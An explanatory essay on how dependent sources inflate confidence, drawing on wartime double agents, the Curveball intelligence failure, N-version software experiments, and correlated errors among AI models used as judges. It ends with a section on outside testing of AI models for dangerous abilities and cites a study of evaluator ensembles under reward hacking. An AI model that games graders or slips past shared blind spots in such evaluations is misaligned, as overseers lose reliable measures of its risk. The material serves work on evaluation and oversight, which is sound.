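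The calculation is easiest in odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance is odds of 1 to 4. The neighbour's report multiplies the odds by four, which makes them even, or 50%. If the local source is a different witness who is equally reliable and hasn't spoken to the neighbour, the second report multiplies the odds by four again, which makes them 4 to 1, or 80%. If the local source is the neighbour, the director should stay at 50%, because the team would have passed on the neighbour's story whether or not it was true. Counting the story twice would wrongly raise the director's estimate to 80%, and counting it five times would raise it to 99.6%.

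Often the director won't know whether the team is repeating the neighbour's story or has its own witness. Suppose the two are equally likely, and that a separate witness would report drums 80% of the time if they were there and 20% of the time if they weren't. The chance of getting the second report is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 90% if the drums exist and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 60% if they don't. The report therefore multiplies the odds by only 1.5, which takes her from 50% to 60%. A report she knew came from a separate witness would have taken her to 80%, so an even chance of copying removes two-thirds of the gain.

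Circular reporting is hard to spot because each office rewrites what it receives, so the copies may not look alike.

### Garbo's invented network

During the Second World War, British intelligence created false confirmation on purpose. Juan Pujol, a Spaniard who loathed Nazism, offered his services to the British three times in 1941, in Madrid and Lisbon, and they turned him away. He persuaded German intelligence to send him to London as a spy, but according to MI5's *Agent GARBO*, he went to Lisbon instead and made up his reports using a guidebook to England. British codebreakers later found German submarines preparing to attack a convoy that existed only in one of his messages.

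The British brought Juan Pujol García to London in April 1942 and gave him the codename Garbo. He and his MI5 case officer, Tomás Harris, invented 27 sub-agents, including a Venezuelan in Glasgow and an indiscreet American sergeant. If the Germans discovered that a report was false, Garbo could blame the sub-agent who had supposedly supplied it.

Garbo was one of many double agents who pretended to spy for Germany while working for Britain. Tavares (2001) explains in *Operation Fortitude*, a paper written at a US Air Force staff college, that the Germans made their spies easy to catch by telling each new agent to contact one already in Britain. The agents already there were working for MI5. Tavares says that by August 1940 Britain controlled every German agent in the country.

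In 1944 the Allies used these agents to hide their plan to land in Normandy. The agents reported that the First US Army Group, under General George Patton, was waiting in south-east England to attack the Pas de Calais, the part of France nearest to Dover. The army group was fictitious, although the agents also assigned some real divisions to it. In late April, Garbo reported that two American divisions had moved to the Dover area. A few days later a Polish air force officer, codenamed Brutus, reported the same thing. Garbo and Brutus were both working for the British, and the divisions were still in the west of the country.

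German analysts could also compare the agents' reports with intercepted radio messages, a different kind of evidence. But the British had arranged for small radio units to imitate the traffic of a whole army group, and had planned dummy landing craft for any German pilot who flew over to look. They were also reading coded German messages, so they could see which stories the Germans believed and adjust the rest.

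Counting all of Garbo's reports as one source would have helped the Germans a little, but Brutus and the radio traffic would still have looked like independent confirmation. They also needed to ask whether someone could be controlling everything they heard from Britain.

Even a small chance of such control weakens the evidence from agreement. Suppose there was a 10% chance that Britain controlled all the agents and would make them tell the same story, whether or not it was true. Otherwise, the agents worked separately, and each would report a true claim 80% of the time and a false one 20% of the time. If the claim initially had a 20% chance of being true, one report would raise that to 42%, and three matching reports would raise it to 57%. Each further matching report would then lower the probability, which would fall to 33% after ten. This happens because ten agents working separately would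 all report a true claim only 11% of the time, whereas ten controlled agents would always agree.

The Germans had reasons to suspect that Garbo was under British control. Shortly after the Normandy landings, he broadcast for two hours. Several historians quoted in *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)*, a post on the researcher's blog Coldspur, wonder why nobody in German intelligence asked how he had avoided capture. One notes that Britain told its own agents in occupied Europe to transmit for less than five minutes.

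Garbo also had an excellent record, because MI5 had him send the Germans accurate reports that arrived too late to be useful. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in 1942, he posted a letter about a convoy with Mediterranean camouflage, timed to arrive after the landings. The Germans apologised for the delay and called his reports "magnificent". Giving more weight to sources that have been right before would have increased his influence.

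### What the Germans believed

In a long broadcast in the early hours of 9 June, Garbo claimed that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come in the Pas de Calais. According to Tavares, Hitler had the message by ten that evening. By half past seven the next morning he had cancelled orders to move troops to Normandy, which stopped the 1st SS Panzer Division. MI5 says the Germans kept 21 divisions in the Pas de Calais throughout July and August.

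The sequence of events suggests the message mattered but doesn't show how much. A German agent in Stockholm whom MI5 did not control had reached the same conclusion from his Swedish military contacts. Another agent there predicted attacks on Norway and Denmark within days. Tavares treats these reports as independent corroboration of Garbo's, and they may have looked that way in Berlin. But none of the predicted attacks happened, so Berlin was also getting wrong reports from people the British did not control.

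The Germans had their own reasons to expect an attack on the Pas de Calais. It offered the most direct route to Germany, and Hitler had long thought it the most likely target. According to HistoryNet, the historian Mary Kathryn Barbier argues that the deception mainly reinforced this belief. She also points out that Allied bombing had damaged the French transport network so badly that German troops in the Pas de Calais probably couldn't have reached Normandy quickly anyway.

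Before the landings, the deception had not settled where the Germans expected them. Liberation Trilogy's *A Bodyguard of Lies* quotes a German intelligence brief of 5 June that still listed the whole coast from the Scheldt estuary to Normandy as the most probable target. The historian David Kenyon, quoted by Coldspur, warns against assuming that the High Command believed everything that German military intelligence believed. The intelligence service's foreign stations passed on scraps of information partly to justify their salaries and expenses.

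The clearest effect was on the German estimate of Allied strength. According to Tavares, German intelligence had counted 79 divisions in Britain by May 1944, when there were 52. The CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* describes how leaks and double agents led Colonel von Roenne, who ran the German army's intelligence on the western Allies, to overestimate their forces. Only about eight divisions landed in Normandy at first, so anyone who believed the German count could reasonably conclude that a larger attack was coming.

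### Curveball and the mobile laboratories

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, and said it had mobile facilities for making them. Postwar investigators found neither. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, from a presidential inquiry, traces the claim about mobile facilities almost entirely to one man.

The man, codenamed Curveball, was an Iraqi chemical engineer seeking asylum in Germany. German intelligence questioned him and passed the results to the Pentagon's human intelligence service, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not give the Americans direct access to him. According to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability*, the Senate Intelligence Committee found that translating the reports into English had also caused some misunderstandings.

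The Pentagon service saw its role as only passing on information and left the analysts to judge whether Curveball was telling the truth. The analysts could assess whether his story was technically plausible, but not whether he had seen what he described. A German representative had told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, but the chief thought this was "no big deal" because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence.

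Three other human sources reported on the mobile laboratories, one of them linked to the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein.

| Source | Reports on mobile laboratories | What happened to the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | Family members and travel records placed him outside Iraq at the time of a 1998 accident he claimed to have seen; the CIA declared his reports fabricated in May 2004 |
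| Another asylum seeker | 1 | He contradicted his own report in October 2003 |
| INC source | 1 | The Pentagon service declared him a fabricator in May 2002 |
| Fourth source | 1 | He described units on trucks and railway cars, but postwar investigators found no evidence of any |

The agencies had discredited the INC source five months before the October estimate, but still used his report. The Pentagon service had issued a warning about him without recalling the report or attaching the warning to it, so analysts had to remember the warning and recognise that the report was his. His information also appeared in Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the United Nations in February 2003. A Pentagon official who knew about the warning attended meetings to prepare the speech but did not realise that the material came from him.

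The October estimate attributed the claim about mobile laboratories to "multiple sensitive sources". That was literally true, but about 97% of the reports came from Curveball. The commission also found that a series of items in the president's daily briefing could look like growing confirmation even when they all had the same source.

Some of the other evidence for Curveball's story was just as weak. Satellite images showed that buildings he had described existed, but a sceptical CIA officer pointed out that this only proved he had been there. Contractors confirmed that his design for a mobile laboratory could work, but a competent engineer could have invented a workable design. In the earlier calculation's terms, such evidence was almost as likely if he was lying as if he was telling the truth, so it should hardly have changed the odds. Several countries' intelligence services met in 2001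 and judged his core claims reliable, but they were all assessing the same man's account.

When American-led forces found two suspicious trailers in 2003, the CIA cited them as probable mobile laboratories. Curveball looked at photographs and identified parts similar to those he had described. The trailers seemed to confirm his story, but their identification as laboratories relied partly on him. Investigators later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

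Evidence against him had emerged before the war. In 2001 two foreign services noticed that a wall blocked the path he said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts discounted this, speculating that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. But they accepted single reports from people they knew little about when those reports fitted the story.

The other three sources do not appear to have been repeating Curveball, and the commission reported no evidence that the INC had directed him, so this was only partly circular reporting. False stories can agree without a common author if the people collecting them expect a particular answer and discard whatever conflicts with it. Asylum seekers may also have reason to say what they think their hosts want to hear, and the CIA suspected that Curveball had lied to gain permanent asylum.

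The October estimate had problems beyond Curveball. According to *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004), the Senate committee found that the estimate's claims about Iraq's chemical, biological and nuclear programmes were overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports.

### Two spies at Los Alamos

The Soviet atomic bomb project had better sources in Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, and Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American. Both worked at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. They passed information to Soviet intelligence through different couriers, and neither knew that the other was a spy. Both described implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze plutonium until a nuclear chain reaction starts.

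The agreement between Fuchs's and Hall's reports was useful because it made some errors much less likely. If Fuchs had misunderstood the design, or if American security officers had caught him and were feeding him false figures, his account would probably have conflicted with Hall's. But the two men worked in the same laboratory, so if its scientists had made a mistake, both might have reported it faithfully. Their agreement could therefore show what the Americans were building, but not whether it would work.

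Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the Soviet project, worried about deception from the beginning. In March 1943, he considered whether someone had invented the earlier material from Britain to mislead Soviet scientists. They lacked the equipment to check much of it, but after studying it closely he concluded that it was genuine. Yulii Khariton, who led the design of the first Soviet bomb, recalled that his team had to verify the American design with its own calculations and experiments. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 closely followed that design.

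Soviet intelligence knew which spy had supplied what, so it could have compared Hall's reports with those of Fuchs, and histories of the project often say that Hall's confirmed Fuchs's. The better-known Soviet records give clearer evidence that scientists checked the stolen information against their own work. Those checks were also more valuable for building a bomb, because they could have caught a mistake that both spies had copied.

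### Grading the source and the information

Many intelligence services grade each report twice. In the version NATO has used, a letter from A to E rates the source, from completely reliable to unreliable, and F means that nobody can judge the source's reliability. A number from 1 to 5 rates the information itself, from confirmed to improbable, and 6 means that nobody can judge its truth. A doubtful rumour from a usually reliable agent would receive B4, and a known liar's story that other sources confirm would receive E1.

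This separation would have helped with Curveball. In the October estimate, analysts called him "credible", apparently meaning only that his story was technically plausible. The commission thought an ordinary reader would take the word to mean he was reliable. Giving him an F and grading his story separately would have been clearer.

Under NATO's definition, information gets the top grade only if it agrees with what is already on file and certainly comes from a different source. The next grade, "probably true", is available when nobody can guarantee that the sources are independent, as long as the quantity and quality of earlier reports make the information likely. This makes the second grade vulnerable to circular reporting, because many reports can count as a large quantity even if they all come from one person.

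Analysts also find it hard to keep the two grades apart. Baker, McKendry and Mace (1968) studied reports from a US Army exercise and found that the letters and numbers usually matched, A with 1 and B with 2. Samet (1975) found that army officers disagreed widely about how likely a report with a given grade was to be true, and that the number influenced them more than the letter. If analysts give good sources good numbers, the second grade adds little. A conscientious German officer could have given Garbo an A1, with A for his record and 1 because Brutus agreed with him.

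### Trace each report before counting it

Before the director counts a report as confirmation, she should trace it to the person, document or measurement it came from. If two reports share a source, she should count them once. If their sources differ, she should still ask whether one party could have influenced both, and whether the confirming report would have been different if the claim were false.

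Tracing reports to a shared source can be quick. In October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome documents describing an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. The CIA already had three reports about the deal from a foreign government's intelligence service, but it did not examine the documents properly for months. When the International Atomic Energy Agency received copies, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. One referred to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that the three reports had been based on the forged documents, and recalled them.

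Intelligence officers can reasonably object that tracing a report may expose the person who supplied it. One CIA message warned that if anyone exposed Curveball, the family he had left in Iraq would be killed. A foreign service may also stop sharing its agents' reports if it expects its ally to identify the agents.

An analyst can count sources without knowing who they are if the agency gives each source a permanent number and attaches it to every report. Readers would then see that reports 12 and 57 came from the same person. When two services refuse to reveal their sources to each other, an official whom both trust could compare the names and say only whether they match. Some services might not accept an official learning that much, and the official might still miss two agents who had heard the same rumour.

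American agencies knew that about 100 reports came from Curveball alone, and could have told policymakers this without revealing his name. Secrecy therefore does not excuse the way they presented his information. The refusal to let American officers question him did more harm, because it kept them from testing his story properly. When the CIA finally interviewed him in March 2004, he could not explain the wall.

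If secrecy prevents the director from tracing the reports, she should not automatically dismiss the second one. If it came from a separate witness, ignoring it would leave her estimate at 50% when it should be 80%, and that mistake could be serious if families live above the drums. She can ask the team how likely it is that both reports have the same origin, even if the team won't reveal the origin. If the team says one chance in four, the earlier calculation gives 68%.

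## Can dependence between estimates be measured?

The director can measure how often her two teams go wrong together if she has enough cases with known answers. Suppose a national agency keeps a file of 400 dangerous sites that contractors eventually dug up, and both teams had judged every site beforehand. Each team missed the danger at 40 sites, or 10%. If their misses were independent, we would expect both teams to miss the danger at 1% of the sites, or four. Suppose they both missed it at 13 sites, or 3.25%. Chance would produce a figure that high less than once in a thousand times, and the correlation between the teams' misses is (0.0325 − 0.01)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.25.

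The test needs answers from outside both channels, because reports of 74 and 77 tonnes would look the same whether or not both teams had missed the pit. At any site, the same two reports also fit a higher true figure if both errors are lower by the same amount. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove the general result for AI models that score other models' answers. Without an outside reference or further assumptions, nobody can work out from the scores how much error the scoring models share.

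### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Engineers can run a computer program on a million inputs, whereas few agencies have dug up 400 sites. Researchers proposed N-version programming in 1978 to make software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority result becomes the output. The idea came from backup hardware, which works because parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design mistakes need not behave the same way.

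Engineers were already using the method in the 1980s. The Airbus A310, for example, used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. Analysts who calculated the reliability of such systems assumed that the versions would fail independently, but earlier experiments had not tested this properly. Two of those experiments treated an answer as correct whenever two versions agreed, so they could not have detected a shared mistake.

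Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested the assumption directly. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor. The students could use the same reference books but not discuss the project with each other. Before the experiment began, each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

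The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been run on several million cases. Six of the 27 never failed, and the others were right more than 99% of the time. The average failure rate was 7 in 10,000. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. If they had failed independently at that average rate, the chance of seeing even one such input among the million would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

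The extra programs still reduced failures despite the dependence. In groups of three, at least two programs failed together on about 4 inputs in 100,000, so voting made failure roughly 17 times rarer than with one program. If the programs had failed independently, voting would have made failure more than 400 times rarer.

### Criticisms and replies

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several of his former students attacked the experiment. They said that students had written the programs casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said that their own experiments had reached different results.

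In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before the 200 acceptance tests, and that the programs were very reliable. By contrast, the programs failed on 27% of inputs in the only experiment by their critics with a published individual failure rate, though Knight and Leveson accepted that those inputs might have been unusually hard. They found no sign that the critics' later study had tested independence, because it had counted identical faults in the programs' code, whereas a voting system depends on whether the programs fail on the same input.

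A NASA-led group that included one of the critics later ran 20 programs on 921,000 inputs and also rejected independence, though the dependence seems to have been weaker. The average program failed on 0.6% of inputs. Groups of three failed on 0.02%, roughly twice the rate expected under independence, compared with more than twenty times in the original experiment. So the critics had a point that one classroom exercise could not show how strongly other programs' failures would be correlated. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence did not hold for their problem, and the critics had no controlled experiment showing that a stricter process would reduce the correlation.

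They also disagreed about what counts as a failure. Knight and Leveson counted a group of three as failing whenever two programs were wrong, even if their wrong answers differed. One critic objected that a voting system gives a wrong output only if the wrong answers match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. That is true of an anti-missile system, where there is no time to investigate. But Swedish State Railways used two programs to control signals and turned the lights red if they disagreed, so different wrong answers would usually have caused only a delay. The director can also wait, so she should count cases where both teams made the same mistake separately from cases where they made different ones.

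According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are again experimenting with writing many versions of a program because language models have made them easy to write.

### Some cases are hard for everyone

The students had not copied each other, and programs that failed together sometimes contained different mistakes, even in unrelated parts of the code. In *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) examined these faults to explain how different mistakes could cause failures on the same input. The students had also given surprisingly similar answers when the researchers asked which parts of the problem were hardest.

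Eckhardt and Lee had published a simple explanation in 1985. Some inputs are harder than others, and programmers working separately are all more likely to fail on the hard ones. Their failures can therefore be independent on each input but correlated across the full set of inputs.

Suppose nine out of ten dangerous sites are easy, and each of the director's two teams misses the danger at 5% of them. The rest are on wet clay, where each team misses the danger at 55% of sites. Each team's overall miss rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. Within each kind of site, the teams' misses are independent, so both teams miss 0.05² = 0.25% of the easy sites and 0.55² = 30.25% of the wet clay sites. Overall, both miss 0.9 × 0.25% + 0.1 × 30.25% = 3.25%. That is 13 sites in 400, the same as in the agency's file, even though the teams never shared documents or spoke by telephone.

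In general, if θ is the chance that a team using a given procedure fails on a particular case, two separate teams using that procedure both fail with probability:

average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is what the probability of joint failure would be if the teams failed independently. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard. Otherwise it makes joint failures more common, and separating the teams more strictly does not change this.

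Choosing a second team that uses a different method can help. Suppose a records team misses 10% of the dangerous sites, both on and off clay. It and the drillers will then both miss 0.9 × 5% × 10% + 0.1 × 55% × 10% = 1% of the dangerous sites, the same as if their misses were independent. If the records team instead misses 11% of the dangerous sites off clay but only 1% of those on clay, its overall miss rate is still 10%, but both teams now miss only 0.55%. The director should therefore choose a second team that does well where the first does badly.

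### Estimating what both teams missed

Often nobody knows the right answers. If each team produces a list, such as the flaws it found in a plant's design, the director can use the overlap to estimate how many flaws neither team found. Biologists developed this method, capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked.

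Suppose one team finds 30 flaws and another finds 24, of which 18 are on both lists. The first team found 18 of the second team's 24 flaws, or 75%. If it also found 75% of all the flaws, there are 30/0.75 = 40 in total. Multiplying the two teams' totals and dividing by the overlap gives the same result, 30 × 24/18 = 40. Together the teams found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different flaws, so about four remain unseen. Even if the assumptions hold, chance alone gives this estimate a typical error of about three flaws.

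The calculation assumes that a flaw on the second list is no more likely than any other to be on the first. If some flaws are easy for both teams to find and others are hard for both, the overlap will consist mostly of easy ones. The first team will then seem more thorough than it is, and the estimate will be too low. The table shows how the same lists could come from a design with 60 flaws. The figures are averages, so some are not whole numbers.

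| Kind of flaw | True number | First team finds | Second team finds | Both find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 20 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Hard | 40 | 12 | 6 | 1.8 |
| All | 60 | 30 | 24 | 18 |

The director would still calculate 40, but 24 flaws would remain unseen instead of four. If the teams are likely to overlook the same things, she should treat the estimate as a minimum. The estimate will be too high if the teams divide the work, because the overlap will be artificially small. Mistaking two descriptions of the same flaw for two different flaws also makes the estimate too high.

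Census offices use this method on whole countries. They run a separate survey after the census, match people between the two, and estimate how many were in neither. But someone who avoids the census-taker, or who has no fixed address, is also likely to be missing from the survey. The estimate is then too low, an error statisticians call correlation bias.

One remedy is to estimate separately for each group of people who are about equally easy to count, such as homeowners of a certain age. In the table, the easy flaws give 18 × 18/16.2 = 20 and the hard ones 12 × 6/1.8 = 40, which add up to the correct total of 60. This works only if the office can identify the groups that matter, and people within a group can still differ.

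The US Census Bureau has also used outside information to correct its estimates for adult men. Suppose the census and survey imply that a group contains 1,000 women and 900 men, but records of births, deaths and migration imply 95 men for every 100 women. The bureau would raise the number of men to 950. This correction assumes that the ratio is right and that the estimate for women has no correlation bias.

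A third team's list can also help, because the director can check whether the flaws on it appear on both of the other lists more often than they would if those two lists were independent. But she still has to assume something about the flaws that all three teams missed.

### AI models that choose the same wrong answer

AI models are easy to test for dependence, because researchers can give hundreds of them the same questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer an average of 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had picked wrong answers at random, the rates would have been 13% and 33%.

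Models agreed more when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. Accurate models also agreed more, even when their companies and architectures differed. The researchers found a similar pattern in a smaller test, in which 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, although human ratings are a less certain standard.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong, so they do not show how often two models fail on the same question. Random guessing is also a low baseline. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two people who had never met would probably choose the same wrong answer more often than random guessing would predict. If the answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share a mistake.

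The shared errors matter when one model grades another's answers. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. This method counted wrong answers as correct when they matched the key, so it overrated models less accurate than the one that supplied the key, especially those from the same company. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever the key was wrong.

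Kohli measured joint failure more directly, using the panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as right if it matched the majority view of 100 people. Kohli then correlated the right and wrong answers of every two models across the items. The average correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent ones by the formula for the effective number of estimates. All nine were wrong on 51 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

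Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The table compares majority voting in that test and in Kohli's four tests. Kohli estimated the last column for those four by simulating independent judges with the same pattern of errors. The Colombian law figure in that column is a rougher calculation from the models' average accuracy of 75%.

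| Task | Models | Majority vote | Best single model | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two sentences, first set | 9 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| Relation between two sentences, second set | 9 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| More plausible of two explanations | 9 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Better of two AI answers | 9 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |
| Colombian law | 15 | 84.3% | 90.5% | about 98% |

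The best single model matched or beat the majority vote in every test except the first, where the difference was negligible. But a user without the answers would not know which model was best. For that user, voting is still worthwhile because the majority was more accurate than the average model, by about 4 percentage points in the first test and 10 points on Colombian law.

Manrique and colleagues also report that at least one model was right on 98.4% of the law questions, which is about what random guessing would produce. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time. The result is therefore little evidence for their conclusion that the group "knows" the answers.

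Some of the shared errors in these tests come from the questions. Several of the hardest legal questions referred to a document the models had not received or to a ruling probably too recent for them to know. In one, the option gave a figure as "thirty percent (10%)". Kohli deliberately included many sentences that people disagreed about, so the majority view was not always clearly correct. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent ones.

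Kohli also argues that item difficulty explains little of the gap in the first test, because adjusting for how much people disagreed about each item reduced the gap by only 7%. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation could still apply, since an item that people find easy may be hard for every model.

### How many people is a panel worth?

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, gave 32 newer models the two sentence tasks and the explanation task. When they scored answers only as right or wrong, the models were worth 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes, slightly fewer than Kohli's nine models. This implies average correlations of 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 for the older panel. The increase would fit the finding that better models make more similar mistakes, but it could also arise because the newer panel included several models from most of the companies.

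The researchers then measured how closely the panel reproduced the split of labels among the 100 people, for example 60% choosing one label, 30% another and 10% the third. They also calculated how many randomly chosen people would come equally close. The 32 models came as close as 2.3, 3.8 and 3.4 people on the three tasks. Adding more models with similar errors would raise these figures to at most about 2.4, 4.0 and 3.7.

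A third measure, based only on how varied the models' errors were, gave the panel an effective size of between 4.2 and 6.5 people. Varied errors need not cancel, because some models may make much larger errors than others. So a panel has no single effective size, and anyone who quotes one should say what the panel was for. All three measures come from classification tasks, so they don't show how many people the models could replace in other work.

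### Thirty answers to one question

Voting tests cannot show whether errors in opposite directions cancel, as they should when the director averages tonnages. Fortuna and Bertalanič studied numerical estimates instead in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026). They gave 15 models 529 questions that people can only answer roughly, and collected 2.5 million answers. They measured error in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high and one ten times too low had equal and opposite errors.

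They split each error into the model's average error on that question, which all its answers shared, and each answer's deviation from that average. On a given question, the deviations were almost uncorrelated, so averaging removed them. But averaging left the shared error in place, and that error accounted for a median of 91% of the variance in errors across questions. Averaging 30 answers from the same model therefore reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been at least 74%.

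Different models also tended to be wrong on the same questions in the same direction. All 15 overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, with the crossover at about two million. This pattern explained only part of the similarity, because the correlation between two models' average errors was still between 0.60 and 0.69 with the pattern removed.

Debate made the models' answers agree more without making them much more accurate, as in some of the experiments with people. After five copies of a model saw each other's answers and revised their own twice, the spread of their answers fell by 93%, but the error they shared on each question hardly changed. In a second set of tests, models that reread only their own answers improved at least as much as models that debated.

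The researchers used small and medium-sized models that anyone can download, with extended reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to the strongest systems. They flagged 5.5% of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing those answers made little difference.

### Which remedies reduce the dependence?

Buying models from different companies helps less than people might expect. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation between models from the same family was only 0.05 higher than between models from different families, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel's effective size from 2.2 to 1.9. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a larger benefit from mixing models. Combining five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with the average for teams that each used only one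 of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures they tried was significantly better than a team using only the most accurate model.

Models' measured errors are a better guide to their dependence than their brand names. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two members with less accurate models that made different mistakes. In every case, they found a new panel that was 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points more accurate and had errors that were at least 25% more varied. However, they chose and tested the panels on the same items, so some of the improvement may be luck.

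Changing a model's instructions does not give it a different method. Kohli reworded the prompt, reversed the order of the labels and made the models' output more random, but the effective size stayed at about 2.2. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.9. Fortuna and Bertalanič gave each model its own template for breaking down the problem, which reduced error by 4.6%, but the reduction was not statistically significant after they corrected for the number of prompts they tried. Having the models list factors for a calculator to multiply made the estimates much worse, because the factors were wrong.

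A second method is more likely to help if it uses different evidence. For example, one model could answer a legal question from memory while another system looks up the statute, or a model could predict what a program will do while a computer runs the program. Manrique and colleagues recommend basing answers on authoritative sources for a similar reason, but they only tested models answering from memory, so they did not measure how much using sources would reduce shared errors.

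Measuring dependence requires answers from outside the models, which human checkers can supply. In Kohli's main test, checking only the items on which the nine models disagreed would catch about 90% of the majority's errors, but people would have to check 681 of the 1,000 items and would miss the 29 on which all nine models gave the same wrong answer. Also checking a random sample of the unanimous items would show how far to trust the models when they agree. The checkers should answer before they see the models' choices, or they may adopt the models' mistakes.

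AI judges can reduce human checking, but perhaps not by much. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that when a judge is no more capable than the model it judges, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of true answers needed by more than half.

The last remedy is to measure the correlations and correct for them. Kohli chose weights to minimise the correlated error. These weights closed 21% of the gap between the majority vote and independent voting on one task, but did worse than the plain majority on another. Forecasters face the same instability when they estimate weights from limited data. Fortuna and Bertalanič corrected each model's answers using questions with known answers, which removed the model's overall tendency to guess high or low, but not its errors on particular questions.

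Correcting the stated uncertainty is safer than changing the weights. If a director finds a correlation of about 0.4 between nine equally good estimates, she can still take their simple average, but she should give it the margin of error of two independent estimates rather than nine.

### When the danger is harder than the test

Suppose the director's file of past sites contains only easy ones. Each team missed the danger at 5% of them and both missed it at 0.25%, as expected if their errors were independent. She then sends the teams to a site on wet clay, where there is a 30% chance that both miss the danger, more than a hundred times the rate in the file. That rate was accurate for easy sites, but it doesn't apply to a different mix of sites.

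Files of known cases are likely to over-represent the easy ones. People dig up a site because somebody suspected it, so a site that both teams declared safe may never enter the file. The agency's records include only the 13 joint misses that were discovered in some other way, perhaps when a builder struck a drum. The true number could be much higher, and the missing cases would show the strongest dependence.

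Dependence is also hard to measure when failures are very rare. If two safety systems each fail once in 10,000 uses, and they fail independently, both will fail together once in 100 million uses on average. To show with 95% confidence that joint failures are no more common than that, engineers would need about 300 million tests without a joint failure, 300 times as many tests as Knight and Leveson ran. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail, and that arguments from judgement are too weak to replace experiments.

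The director has no past cases for a new kind of danger. She could look at how the correlation changes from the easiest known cases to the hardest, and assume that the new one resembles the hardest. She could also have somebody bury harmless drums in awkward places and see which ones both teams miss, but this tests only the places that person thinks of. Knight and Leveson suspected that people who write test cases for software tend to overlook the same things as the programmers. The person burying the drums may likewise overlook the same places as the teams, such as under a loading bay.

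## How independent are outside tests of dangerous AI capabilities?

An AI company about to release a model has much the same problem as the director. It can't observe directly whether the model would help somebody break into a hospital's computers, so it runs tests, and it often asks an outside group to run some too. The outside group may be a nonprofit such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), or a commercial firm. The outside testers normally use a copy of the model that the company supplies, for as long as the company allows, and sometimes with the company's software. How much their estimate adds to the company's own depends on which steps they carried out themselves.

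### From a threat to an estimate of risk

Both channels start by deciding what would be dangerous. A developer worried that an unskilled criminal could use the model to break into a company's network might set a level of ability at which it would add safeguards. If outside testers consider only the same threat, both channels will overlook whatever the developer left out, such as a skilled criminal who uses the model to attack a hundred companies at once. Readers can rarely check whether this has happened, because neither companies nor evaluators usually publish much about the threats they have in mind, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026).

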